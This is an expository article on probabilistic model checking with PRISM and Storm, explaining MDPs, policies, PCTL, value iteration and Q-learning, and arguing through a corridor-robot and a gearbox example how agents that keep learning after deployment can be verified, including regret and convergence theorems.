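# Verifying agents that learn and adapt within formal probabilistic models

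## Probabilistic models, model checking and learning agents

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An engineer models the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them and writes the requirement as a formula. A program then calculates the probability that the formula holds in the model. The result accounts for every run the model allows, including rare ones that testing would probably miss, but its accuracy depends on how well the model represents the system.

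Probabilistic model checking grew out of work in the 1980s on programs that make random choices. As Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, researchers wanted to show that such programs were correct, which is hard to do by hand when several processes run at once. The method was later applied to communication protocols, and one analysis of Bluetooth used models with more than 10<sup>10</sup> states. More recently, much of the interest has moved to robots, and from checking a finished design to computing a good controller for it. Some robots keep learning from experience, however, and Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) wrote in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that none of their models could represent agents that learn.

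PRISM and Storm are two widely used programs for this kind of analysis. PRISM is free and open source, and its current version, 4.11, dates from 9 October 2026. Storm also reads models written in PRISM's language, and its version 1.13.0 came out on 16 May 2026. Storm's developers stress its speed and Python interfaces.

### Markov chains, MDPs and policies

The simplest of the models is the Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state, so anything in the past that matters for the future has to be part of the state.

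A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices to a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions, some or all of which are available in each state. For a state s and an available action a, it gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. Labels such as "goal" or "hazard" mark the states that a requirement refers to. In an example from the 2022 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot crosses a small grid, and in one square it can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it moves there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The MDP assigns no probability to the choice of direction. A Markov chain is an MDP with only one available action in every state.

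The modeller chooses what a state records. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's board game in which the players roll a die to pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Each state records the fruit left on the trees, the raven's distance and the last throw. It omits the number of players, who all cooperate, and the contents of the fruit basket, since neither affects who wins. The players' only real decision is which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. The full game still has around 22,500 states, and a cut-down version with two kinds of fruit has 90.

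In the language of PRISM, a model consists mostly of commands like this one:

`[] x=0 -> 0.8:(x'=1) + 0.2:(x'=2);`

When the variable x is 0, it becomes 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. Variables in the standard models are Booleans or integers, and the integers normally have a finite range because the program must be able to list every state.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions; papers on model checking often say "strategy". In its most general form it takes the whole history so far, every state and every action, and returns the next action or a probability for each available action. Policies differ in how much of that history they use:

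- A memoryless policy looks only at the current state. "Take fruit from the fullest tree" is memoryless in the orchard game, because the state already records what is on the trees.
- A finite-memory policy also keeps one of finitely many "modes", which it updates after each action. "Take a different fruit from the one you chose last time" needs a mode for the last choice.
- An infinite-memory policy needs more than any finite number of modes. An example is a rule, in a task that never ends, that compares exactly how often each action has succeeded so far, since the counts have no upper limit.

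A memoryless policy σ names one action per state, so once it is fixed, no choices remain. The result is a Markov chain on the same states, in which the probability of going from s to s′ is P(s, σ(s), s′). *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a player who has two routes to a goal. The upper route is slow because each attempt to enter it succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the player at the start. From the upper state, the player reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and drops with probability 0.2 to a lower state, from which it can return to the start. The other route is fast but has a high risk of a dead end.

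Deleting the risky actions from the diagram gives the Markov chain for the policy that never uses the risky route. Every path in this chain has a definite probability. For example, the probability that the agent fails once to enter the upper route, enters it on the second attempt and then reaches the goal is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

A finite-memory policy also yields a finite Markov chain, but each state of the chain combines a state of the MDP with a mode of the policy. For policies that may depend on the entire history, the general construction has a state for every possible history, and so infinitely many states.

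### Requirements and how a program checks them

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a formal language for requirements about probability. Its main ingredient is the P operator, which puts a bound on the probability that a run of the system has some property. Here are two sample requirements for the grid robot:

P≥0.8 [ F≤10 goal ]

P≥0.99 [ G ¬hazard ]

F means "eventually" and G means "always". The first formula requires the robot to reach the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. The second requires that, with probability at least 0.99, it never enters a hazard. A third common operator is U, which means "until". The formula ¬hazard U goal is true of a run that reaches the goal without meeting a hazard on the way.

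Each of these properties has a single probability in a Markov chain, but in an MDP the probability depends on the policy, so "at least 0.8" is ambiguous on its own. Under the usual convention, described in PRISM's manual page *The P operator*, the bound must hold for all possible policies. To verify the first requirement, a program computes the lowest probability under any policy and checks that it is at least 0.8.

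The other main task is synthesis, in which the program looks for one policy that satisfies the requirement. For an "at least" bound, it therefore computes the highest probability that any policy can achieve. Verification and synthesis can give opposite answers on the same model. Suppose the player with two routes must reach the goal with probability 1. Verification fails because some policies take the fast route and may end in the dead end. Synthesis succeeds because a player who always chooses the slow route eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, however often it has to start again.

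A guarantee has to cover every policy if an unpredictable environment or a scheduler outside the designer's control makes the choices, but one good policy is enough if the controller under design makes them. Stochastic games extend the MDP to several agents, each with its own objective. PRISM can also compute a probability instead of checking it against a bound. The query Pmax=? [ ¬hazard U goal ] returns the highest probability of reaching the goal safely, and PRISM can also produce a policy that attains it. For plain reachability, some memoryless policy is always optimal. More complicated properties can require finite memory, since the right action may depend on which parts of the task the agent has already done.

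Value iteration is the most common way to compute these numbers. Give the goal states the value 1 and all other states 0. Then recompute each non-goal state's value from those of its possible successors, again and again:

x<sub>k+1</sub>(s) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s, a, s′) · x<sub>k</sub>(s′)

The lowest probability is computed the same way, with a minimum in place of the maximum. After k rounds, the value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps, so checking a requirement with a bound of k steps takes only k rounds. Without a step bound, the values converge to the true probability.

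It is hard to know when to stop iterating. For the player who sticks to the slow route, the value of the starting state is 0 after one round, then 0.08, 0.152 and 0.217, slowly approaching 1. When a round adds only 0.001, the value is still about 0.012 short. For years most tools stopped when two successive rounds were close enough. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, showed that this rule can give badly wrong answers. On an MDP with 41 states, PRISM returned about 0.1943 where the correct answer was 0.5. They further developed a remedy called interval iteration, which runs one sequence of values from below and another from above and stops when the two nearly meet, so the true answer lies between them. Hartmanns and colleagues, who compared the main algorithms in two model checkers, recommend a related variant, optimistic value iteration,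 as a sensible default. They also found that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can introduce errors.

### Agents that learn

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent instead finds a policy by trial and error. It acts, observes the next state and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers sometimes use "planning" for computing a policy from an explicit model and "learning" for working from samples alone. The environment is often an MDP in both cases, which is a large part of why verification and RL have drawn closer together.

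Q-learning is one of the standard RL algorithms. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state and action. That number estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Rewards count for less the later they come: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes one entry of the table:

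Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is an error, the difference between the old estimate and the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate η sets how much of this error the agent corrects in each update.

Murphy works through a small example with a column of three squares and an exit at each end, where only the lower exit pays a reward of 1. All table entries start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. In the first episode the agent wanders until it happens to leave by the lower exit, which sets the entry for "down" in the third square to 1. In the second episode it steps from the second square to the third, so "down" in the second square becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode "down" in the first square becomes 0.81. "Down" then has the highest value in every square.

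An agent that always takes the action that looks best might never discover that another is better. Epsilon-greedy exploration is the simplest way to avoid this. The agent takes the action with the highest Q value with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. If it tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the table of Q values converges to the correct values. This guarantee concerns the limit and does not bound the number of accidents during learning, which a random action in a dangerous state can cause. It also assumes that the Q values are stored in a table. In large problems, a neural network usually replaces the table, updates change the network's weights, and the estimates may not converge.

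A discounted Q value is not the probability of reaching a goal, even when the only reward is 1 for reaching it. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps with probability 1 has a discounted value of about 0.86. Discounting is useful in RL because it favours quick solutions and keeps the sum of rewards finite. Baier and colleagues point out that it makes little sense when computing the probability of reaching a state, and model checkers normally leave it out.

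Verification depends heavily on when the agent learns. An agent can do all its learning before deployment, perhaps in a simulator, after which its designers release it with a frozen policy. If that policy is to take the action with the highest Q value in a fixed table, it is memoryless, and combining it with an MDP of the environment gives an ordinary Markov chain.

In online learning the updates continue while the agent is in use. Murphy gives the policy's parameters a time index, θ<sub>t</sub>, and the learning algorithm computes each new set from the previous one and the latest experience. The agent may then meet the same state twice and act differently the second time, because of what happened in between. (RL researchers also use "online" for learning from fresh interaction during training. The sense that matters for verification is learning in service.)

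### A robot with two corridors

A very small example of an online learner is a robot that has ten trips to make and picks one of two corridors for each. The short corridor has the same probability p of a collision on every trip, independent of earlier trips. The robot does not know p. The other corridor is slower and has no collisions. The bad event is two or more collisions in the ten trips.

The robot keeps two counts: n, the number of trips it has made through the short corridor, and f, the number of collisions on those trips. Before each trip it computes

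(1 + f) / (10 + n)

and takes the short corridor only if the result is at most 0.15. Otherwise it takes the slow one.

The fraction estimates p as if the robot had seen ten short trips with one collision before its first real trip. In Bayesian terms, the robot starts with a Beta distribution over p, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 1 and 9. Each collision adds 1 to the first parameter and each clean trip adds 1 to the second, so the mean of the distribution is always (1 + f) / (10 + n). Murphy describes the same updating for "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown chances of success. The corridor robot is simpler than most agents in such problems because it knows one of its two options perfectly and never explores at random.

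Before the first trip the estimate is 1/10 = 0.10, so the robot takes the short corridor. As long as nothing goes wrong it keeps doing so, because every clean trip lowers the estimate further. A first collision raises it, by an amount that depends on how many trips came before:

| First collision on trip | n | f | Estimate afterwards | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/11 ≈ 0.182 | slow |
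| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/12 ≈ 0.167 | slow |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2/13 ≈ 0.154 | slow |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2/14 ≈ 0.143 | short |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 2/17 ≈ 0.118 | short |

After a collision on any of the first three trips, the robot never uses the short corridor again. Trips through the slow corridor change neither n nor f, so the estimate stays above 0.15 however many the robot makes. The robot therefore cannot correct its estimate, even if the short corridor is quite safe and the collision was bad luck.

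After a first collision on trip 4 or later, the estimate stays below the threshold and the robot keeps using the short corridor. Each further trip without a collision lowers the estimate. Only a second collision could make the robot stop using the corridor, since 3/(10 + n) is above 0.15 for every n below 10, but by then the bad event has already happened.

So three clean trips are enough to change how the robot responds to its first collision. Suppose two such robots are about to start their fifth trip, and each has had one collision. The first robot collided on trip 3 and the second on trip 4. They are in the same place, face the same two corridors and follow the same rule, but the first robot has n = 3 and takes the slow corridor, while the second has n = 4 and takes the short one.

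## Why a learning agent does not fit the standard models

Kwiatkowska and colleagues end their 2022 survey with four issues for future work. The last is that none of the models they present can represent agents that learn and adapt. Those models are MDPs, partially observable MDPs (in which the agent sees only part of the state) and stochastic games. Their two examples of what is missing are reinforcement learning and neuro-symbolic reasoning, which combines neural networks with logical rules. They call the issue important but do not explain why the models cannot represent a learning agent.

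Their later work leaves this open. In the 2025 review, Kwiatkowska and colleagues name machine-learning components as a challenge in verifying robots, but their example is a framework that accounts for the uncertainty of a neural network's perception when verifying the whole system. They also discuss self-adaptive software, which changes its behaviour at run time. Analysts have handled it by assuming a worst-case environment or by checking a whole family of configurations, and neither method involves a policy that an agent keeps learning after deployment. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) lists learning inside the systems under verification as a current trend, but its closing list of challenges does not include learning agents. Parker's *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* describes verifying controllers produced by multi-agent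 RL as a natural direction, which again means controllers that have finished learning.

So the 2022 statement comes without an argument, and by the authors' own definitions part of it does not hold.

### A learning rule is already a policy

The 2022 survey defines a policy as a function of the whole history, or path, so far. A Q-learning agent fits this definition, and its learning is mathematically a complicated way of computing that function. Replaying every update along a path, starting from the agent's initial table, gives the table the agent would have at the end of that path. That table determines the next action, or the probability of each action if the agent explores at random.

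The path must contain everything the agent learns from, so the model has to determine the rewards as well as the states. Some learners also make random choices that continue to affect their behavior, such as the initial weights of a neural network. For these learners, the function returns the probability of each action given the path, averaged over the possible choices according to how likely each is given that path.

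*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) also builds its theory on defining an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities, and sees "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". A learning rule selects a "base agent" for each history. The base agents might be all the possible settings of a network's weights, with gradient descent as the rule that moves between them. The paper proves that every agent can be described as switching in this way among the members of some set that does not contain the agent itself, and that there are infinitely many such sets. Even the orchard player who never picks the same fruit twice running could count as a learner that switches between simpler players. Whether an agent "learns" therefore depends partly on how we describe it, and the function from histories to action probabilities does not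 settle the question.

Some of the confusion comes from terminology. RL researchers often reserve "policy" for a rule that depends only on the current state. For example, *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a policy as a map from the agent's state to action probabilities and a learning rule as a map from the history to a policy. A learner then has many policies, one after another, whereas in model checking terms it has a single policy with a lot of memory. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) describe the difference without the word "policy". The action probabilities of a simple fixed agent depend only on the latest observation, while an adaptive agent changes its decisions in response to past observations. Both kinds of agent fall under the 2022 definition.

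For an online learner, the MDP has to span the whole period of service that the requirement covers, even if the work divides into episodes. A model of one trip by the corridor robot contains one choice and no history, so the robot would seem to change its policy between trips. In a model of all ten trips, the path includes the earlier trips, and the robot follows one policy throughout.

### What a guarantee for all policies is worth

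Since a learner is a policy, a requirement that holds for all policies holds for the learner too. In the corridor example, suppose that p = 0.1. The MDP records how many trips the robot has made and how many collisions it has had, and it leaves the choice of corridor open before each trip. The query is

Pmax=? [ F two_collisions ]

A trip through the short corridor may add a collision and a trip through the slow one cannot, so the worst policy always takes the short corridor. It escapes the bad event only if the ten trips bring no collision or exactly one. The highest probability of the bad event is therefore

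1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 = 0.264

Value iteration gives the same number by working back from the last trip. No policy can exceed this number, however much memory the policy has. The bound therefore covers the robot with two counts, a robot with a neural network, and a robot whose engineers replace its software after the fifth trip. If the requirement is a probability of at most 0.3, the verification is complete without examining the learning rule.

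If the requirement is at most 0.15, verification fails because some policies exceed that value, even though this robot does not. A model that includes the robot's two counts gives its true figure, 0.109. The bound is more than twice as high because it also covers robots that keep using the short corridor after any number of collisions, while this one often stops after the first.

Requirements to get something done are even harder to guarantee for all policies. Suppose the robot must use the short corridor at least once, with probability 0.9 or more. The corridor robot does so on its first trip with probability 1. But the lowest probability over all policies is 0, because one policy is to take the slow corridor every time. Guarantees for all policies therefore work best for safety requirements, and only where the environment itself limits the damage an agent can do.

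The standard models are expressive enough to describe the learning agent, since the designer knows the learning rule and two counts fit easily into PRISM's language. Checking every policy instead of this one loses that information. Writing the rule into the model recovers it, but computation then becomes the obstacle.

### Memory that is too large to list

When the model includes the rule, each state has to record what the agent has learned as well as where it is. For the corridor robot, that means n and f. For a Q-learning agent it means the whole table, and for an agent with a neural network it means every weight.

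An MDP has finitely many states by definition, so it cannot represent an agent whose weights range over all real numbers. On a real computer, each weight has finitely many possible values, so the model is finite in principle. But two 32-bit weights alone have 2<sup>64</sup> settings, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. That is more than a billion times the 10<sup>10</sup> states of the Bluetooth models, and practical networks have thousands of weights or more.

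An agent can reach only some of these settings. If its updates are deterministic, the number of possible memories after k steps is at most the number of histories of length k. If each step has four possible outcomes, there are about a million histories after ten steps and about 10<sup>12</sup> after twenty. The model can therefore stay manageable over a short period of use, even when the network is large.

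Over longer periods, the number of states depends largely on how much the learner forgets. The corridor robot's counts do not record the order of its trips, so many histories produce the same memory and can share a state. Gradient descent usually gives slightly different weights when the same experiences come in a different order, so almost every history needs its own state.

Even a network that has stopped learning is hard to check. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews methods for policies whose training is over. It points out that deciding whether such a network chooses an unsafe action for any input in a given region is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. This check covers only one decision and includes no model of the environment. Including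 the environment makes the problem harder, and letting the weights change makes it harder still.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

All the figures so far assume that p is 0.1. The robot learns because it does not know p, and often its designer does not know p either. The bound over all policies is very sensitive to p, going from 0.086 at p = 0.05 to 0.624 at p = 0.2. Parker cautions more generally that the guarantees of probabilistic model checking assume an accurate model.

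It is still true that if p is 0.1, the probability of two collisions is at most 0.264. This can be useful when the designer knows more than the agent, as in a simulator where the designer sets p and the robot has to discover it. But if everyone knew p for the real corridor in advance, a program could compute the best policy directly and the robot would have little reason to learn.

A richer formalism lets the modeller state that p is unknown, but it does not supply the missing information. In a partially observable MDP, p can be a hidden part of the state, but the modeller must then specify which values are possible and how likely each one is. In an uncertain MDP, which replaces each probability with a range, the modeller must justify the range. Both the likelihoods and the ranges have to come from data or assumptions.

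Learning can also lead an agent to places where its model is poor. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. The better the shortcut looks, the more the robot will use it, so improving its behavior takes it away from the data behind its model. Delgrange also reviews methods that verify during learning and finds that they need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need the full dynamics to be known and differentiable, or do not scale to large problems.

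The probabilities may also change over time. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is normal in deployment, where a recommendation system changes its users' tastes, hardware wears out, owners revise their goals, and situations arise that were not in the training. They think the MDP is the wrong foundation for such agents and prefer to describe the environment as a function of the entire history.

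Model checking can handle changes that are foreseen. A daily traffic pattern fits into an MDP once the time of day is part of the state, and a user's taste can be a state variable that the agent's recommendations influence. Changes that nobody foresaw do not fit. A function of the entire history is general enough to include them, but somebody would still have to write that function down before a program could check anything. A change of goals changes the specification, so even a frozen policy then needs a new check.

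### Improvement and convergence

People often want to know whether a learner gets better and whether it eventually settles down. The standard logics can express more of this than one might expect, provided that the agent's memory is part of the state. The logic in the survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues allows temporal operators to be nested, and F G means "from some point on, always". If the label "slow" marks every state in which a robot would choose the slow corridor, then

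P≥0.9 [ F G slow ]

requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually settles on the slow corridor for good.

Convergence of value estimates is harder to state. A label "close" could mark the states in which every estimate is within 0.01 of its correct value, and F G close would then express convergence to within that tolerance. Full convergence requires the same for every positive tolerance, which would take infinitely many formulas. The modeller would also need to know the correct values to place the labels.

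Mathematicians instead prove convergence as a theorem about the algorithm. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives proofs, checked by the Lean 4 proof assistant, that Q-learning and a related method, linear temporal difference learning, converge with probability 1. Such a theorem applies to every environment that satisfies its assumptions, whereas a model checker examines one model at a time, but the theorem does not limit accidents while the agent is learning.

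Checking for improvement means comparing two probabilities, such as the robot's chance of a collision early and late in its service. The P operator compares a probability only with a fixed number. *HyperPCTL* (2018) makes the more general point that PCTL and its extension PCTL\* refer to one path at a time and cannot relate probabilities across independent runs. The paper proposes a logic with quantifiers that allow such comparisons.

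In a Markov chain, the problem is easy to get round by computing both probabilities and comparing them by hand. With p = 0.1, the corridor robot's chance of a collision on its first trip is 0.1. It still uses the short corridor on its tenth trip only if the first three trips were clean and the next six brought at most one collision, which has probability 0.729 × 0.886 ≈ 0.646. Its chance of a collision on that trip is therefore about 0.065, so the robot has become safer, but it also makes more slow trips.

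This does not work so well when choices remain open. One policy may give the highest probability of a collision on the first trip and another the highest on the tenth. In that case, the difference between the two probabilities does not describe any actual agent. The standard logics are limited in what they can express here, but the limit is fairly narrow and does not affect ordinary safety requirements.

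### The argument against static verification

In the NASA technical memorandum *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) reach a more sweeping conclusion than the 2022 survey. They argue that static verification, done before the system is in use, "makes little sense" for online learners. Conventional methods assume a fixed program, but an online learner changes as it learns. In their view, this invalidates all earlier verification, so the checks have to happen at run time.

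The argument holds if the earlier verification covered only the policy the agent had at the time. For example, a robot might begin by taking the slow corridor on every trip, and verifying that policy gives a collision probability of 0. If the robot later learns to prefer the short corridor, that result no longer describes its behavior, and relying on it would be unsafe.

Learning does not invalidate either of the two figures in the corridor example. The bound of 0.264 holds for every policy, so it holds whatever the robot learns. The figure of 0.109 also holds, because the rule for updating the counts and choosing a corridor stays the same for all ten trips. Only the counts change, and the calculation already includes every way they can change. Van Wesel and Goodloe take the current policy to be the system. If the system is instead the learning rule together with its memory, learning does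 not alter it. A wrong value of p could invalidate either figure, but this is equally true for a robot that never learns.

A year earlier, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had argued that verification must either account for the learner's future changes or proceed step by step as the learner changes. Van Wesel and Goodloe in effect dropped the first option. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) makes a milder version of their claim, that properties established at design time can become invalid when learning continues, and this version is correct.

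Van Wesel and Goodloe also make exceptions. They accept conventional verification for learners that designers freeze before deployment, and they accept proofs of convergence. The first exception covers many systems, since Behdin and colleagues report that most deployed RL systems are trained and then frozen, including the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons. Van Wesel and Goodloe, however, write that reinforcement learning commonly happens online.

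Some deployed systems do learn online, however. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and repeats a cycle of deployment and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that updates its estimates from live matches between drivers and riders. Lyft ran extensive experiments to validate the system's safety and performance before the global rollout, and its developers acknowledged that an algorithm that can update itself is hard to trust.

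Some updates are provably harmless. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2011) studied agents that plan with finite-state automata and adapt by making small changes to those plans. She proved that certain kinds of change preserve whole classes of requirements, so the agent does not need to be checked again after them. For other kinds, she developed faster ways to recheck the agent. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies a similar idea to the model of the environment, where each update comes with a proof that it preserves the key safety properties. These results depend on a restricted form of update, and an arbitrary gradient step on a neural network comes with no such proof.

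Finally, van Wesel and Goodloe suggest checking only the parts that have changed. They argue that if the specification held at the start and every change since then is valid, it still holds. This is true of a rule such as "never enter a closed corridor", which a program can check one state at a time, but it can fail for a limit on a probability. Suppose a task has two stages. One policy has a 5% risk of an accident in the first stage and none in the second, and another policy has no risk in the first and a 5% risk in the second. Each has an accident probability of 0.05, which is within a limit of 0.06. A learner that switches from the first policy to the second between the stages takes both risks, so its accident probability is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup> = 0.0975, which is over the limit.

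## Stating what must hold while the agent learns

Before checking a learning agent, an engineer has to decide what "safe" means for it. The word can stand for at least four different requirements:

- The agent breaks no rule while it is learning. For the corridor robot, this might be a limit of 0.15 on the probability of two collisions in its first ten trips.
- The agent has a good policy once it has finished learning.
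- The agent finishes learning within a set number of steps.
- The agent does not lose too much overall compared with one that followed the best policy from the start. This loss is its regret.

An agent can meet some of these and fail others. A robot that collides every day for a month and then stops colliding ends up with a good policy despite the early collisions. A robot that always takes the slow corridor has no collisions, but it never finds out whether the short corridor is safe.

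### Regret

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define regret for an agent that picks one of several actions in each of T rounds:

Regret(T) = T · r\* − Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> r(a<sub>t</sub>)

Here r(a) is the mean reward of action a, r\* is the highest of these means, and a<sub>t</sub> is the agent's action in round t. Because the formula uses means, bad luck after a good choice does not add to the regret.

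To apply this to the corridor robot, suppose that a short trip earns 1 if it is clean and 0 if there is a collision, and that a slow trip always earns 0.85. The short corridor is then the better choice when p is below 0.15, which matches the robot's threshold. If p = 0.1, a short trip earns 0.9 on average, so each slow trip adds 0.05 to the regret. Over ten trips:

| Policy | Expected regret | Probability of two or more collisions |
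|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0 | 0.264 |
| Corridor robot | 0.12 | 0.109 |
| Always slow | 0.5 | 0 |

The policy with the least regret has the most collisions. If a collision earned −1 instead of 0, a short trip would earn only 0.8 on average, and the ranking of the policies by regret would reverse. Regret would then be 0.5 for always short, 0.38 for the corridor robot and 0 for always slow. A limit on regret therefore restricts accidents only as far as the rewards penalise them.

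The corridor robot does badly by this measure over a longer service. It has a 27% chance of a collision in its first three trips, and if it has one, it loses 0.05 on every later trip. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm avoids this permanent loss. It adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions it has tried less often, so UCB eventually returns to an action that had an unlucky start, at the risk of another collision.

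Chen and colleagues prove that with A actions the expected regret of UCB is at most 8√(A T log(T²/δ)), where δ is a small number that sets the size of the bonus. The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Bounds like this are informative only for long periods of service. For two corridors, ten trips and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 99, although the robot cannot lose more than 0.5 in total.

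In an MDP with repeated episodes, regret is the difference between the best policy's value and the value of the policy the agent used, summed over all episodes. A bound on regret also limits how far a final policy falls short of the best one, because if the designer picks one of the agent's past policies at random, its expected shortfall is the average regret per episode. For algorithms whose regret over K episodes grows like √(SAH³K), with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Chen and colleagues derive that about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best value, ignoring logarithmic factors.

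### The gearbox example

Van Wesel and Goodloe work through the requirements for an automatic gearbox whose controller uses Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration. Its state consists of the car's speed, the engine speed in steps of 500 RPM, and the gear. It can shift up, shift down or stay. It earns a large reward for reaching 30 metres per second, divided by the time it took, and incurs penalties for taking more than 40 seconds or for shifts that would break the gearbox. Six of the eight requirements concern the controller's behavior and two concern the learning itself:

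| | Requirement | Depends on | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No shifting down in first gear | Current gear and action | In operation |
| R2 | No shifting up in fifth gear | Current gear and action | In operation |
| R3 | Engine stays at or below 6000 RPM | Response of the car | In operation |
| R4 | Engine stays at or above 1000 RPM, except in first gear | Response of the car | In operation |
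| R5 | No two shifts immediately in a row | Recent actions | In operation |
| R6 | No shifting too quickly | Recent actions | In operation |
| R7 | Learning converges | Algorithm | In advance |
| R8 | The rate of convergence has a bound | Algorithm | In advance |

R1 and R2 are easy to state but fail quickly if nothing enforces them. Suppose the controller explores with probability 0.1 and then picks one of its three actions at random. In first gear, it shifts down by chance about once in 30 decisions, so the probability that it breaks R1 within 100 such decisions is about 97%. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest intercepting illegal actions and making the controller choose again. With this filter, R1 and R2 no longer depend on what the controller has learned, and an engineer can prove in advance that the filter works. The same is true of R5 and R6 if the filter remembers recent actions. So four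 of the six requirements that Van Wesel and Goodloe leave for operation can be verified at the design stage instead, although the filter blocks some actions.

R3 and R4 are harder because the controller has to predict how the engine will respond. Van Wesel and Goodloe propose a probabilistic version that limits the probability of exceeding 6000 RPM to at most 10<sup>−5</sup>, and they propose learning a model of the car alongside the policy. They do not say what period the limit covers. If it applies to each journey separately, a fleet making 100,000 independent journeys could still have a 63% chance of at least one violation. The monitor also needs a margin for sensor error. They assume sensors accurate to within 5%, so an engine running at 6000 RPM may give a reading of only 5700.

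### What convergence theorems assume and conclude

R7 and R8 rest on theorems about the algorithm. The theorem that Zhang proved in Lean for Q-learning has these assumptions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and its probabilities and rewards stay the same.
- The agent chooses its actions by a fixed policy while the table of Q values changes. From any state-action pair it can eventually get to any other, and its returns to a pair do not follow a fixed cycle.
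- The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)<sup>ν</sup>, for some ν between 2/3 and 1.

Under these conditions, the table converges to the correct Q values with probability 1.

Like any result about the limit, this one does not establish how the agent behaves while it is learning. It also concerns only the table. The agent follows a fixed policy, so its actions do not improve unless somebody later switches it to the actions the table recommends.

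The second assumption conflicts with safety during learning. It implies that the agent tries every action in every state again and again, which for the gearbox includes shifting down in first gear. An engineer who relies on this theorem for R7 therefore has to either break R1 or remove the illegal shifts from the MDP. The assumption also fails if a bad shift can destroy the gearbox, because the agent then cannot get back to the other states.

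The theorem does not cover the gearbox controller as designed, because an epsilon-greedy agent changes its policy whenever the ranking of actions in its table changes. Convergence proofs exist on paper for some learners of this kind, but Zhang expects formalising them to require major changes to his framework. Rounding the engine speed to steps of 500 RPM may also mean that the current state no longer determines the probabilities of the next one, so the rounded system may not be an MDP.

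For R8, the designer needs a bound for a finite number of steps. Chen and colleagues present one for Q-learning from a single long run under a fixed policy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, every Q value is within ε of the correct one, with high probability, after about

1 / (μ<sub>min</sub> (1 − γ)<sup>4</sup> ε²)

steps, plus a start-up period that depends on how quickly the run forgets its initial state. Here μ<sub>min</sub> is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and μ<sub>min</sub> = 0.01, this comes to 10<sup>8</sup> steps, or more than three years of driving at one decision per second. A sharper analysis would not help much, since a matching lower bound exists for this algorithm. The value of μ<sub>min</sub> also depends on the environment, which the designer may not know. It is possible to prove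 the formula in advance without knowing what number it gives for this car.

### Proofs checked by machine

Convergence proofs are long and easy to get wrong. Zhang lists several published errors, including a major result that was entirely wrong in a peer-reviewed paper on another RL method, and a major gap in a well-known textbook, fixed in its second edition. A proof assistant such as Lean or Coq accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it rules out mistakes of this kind.

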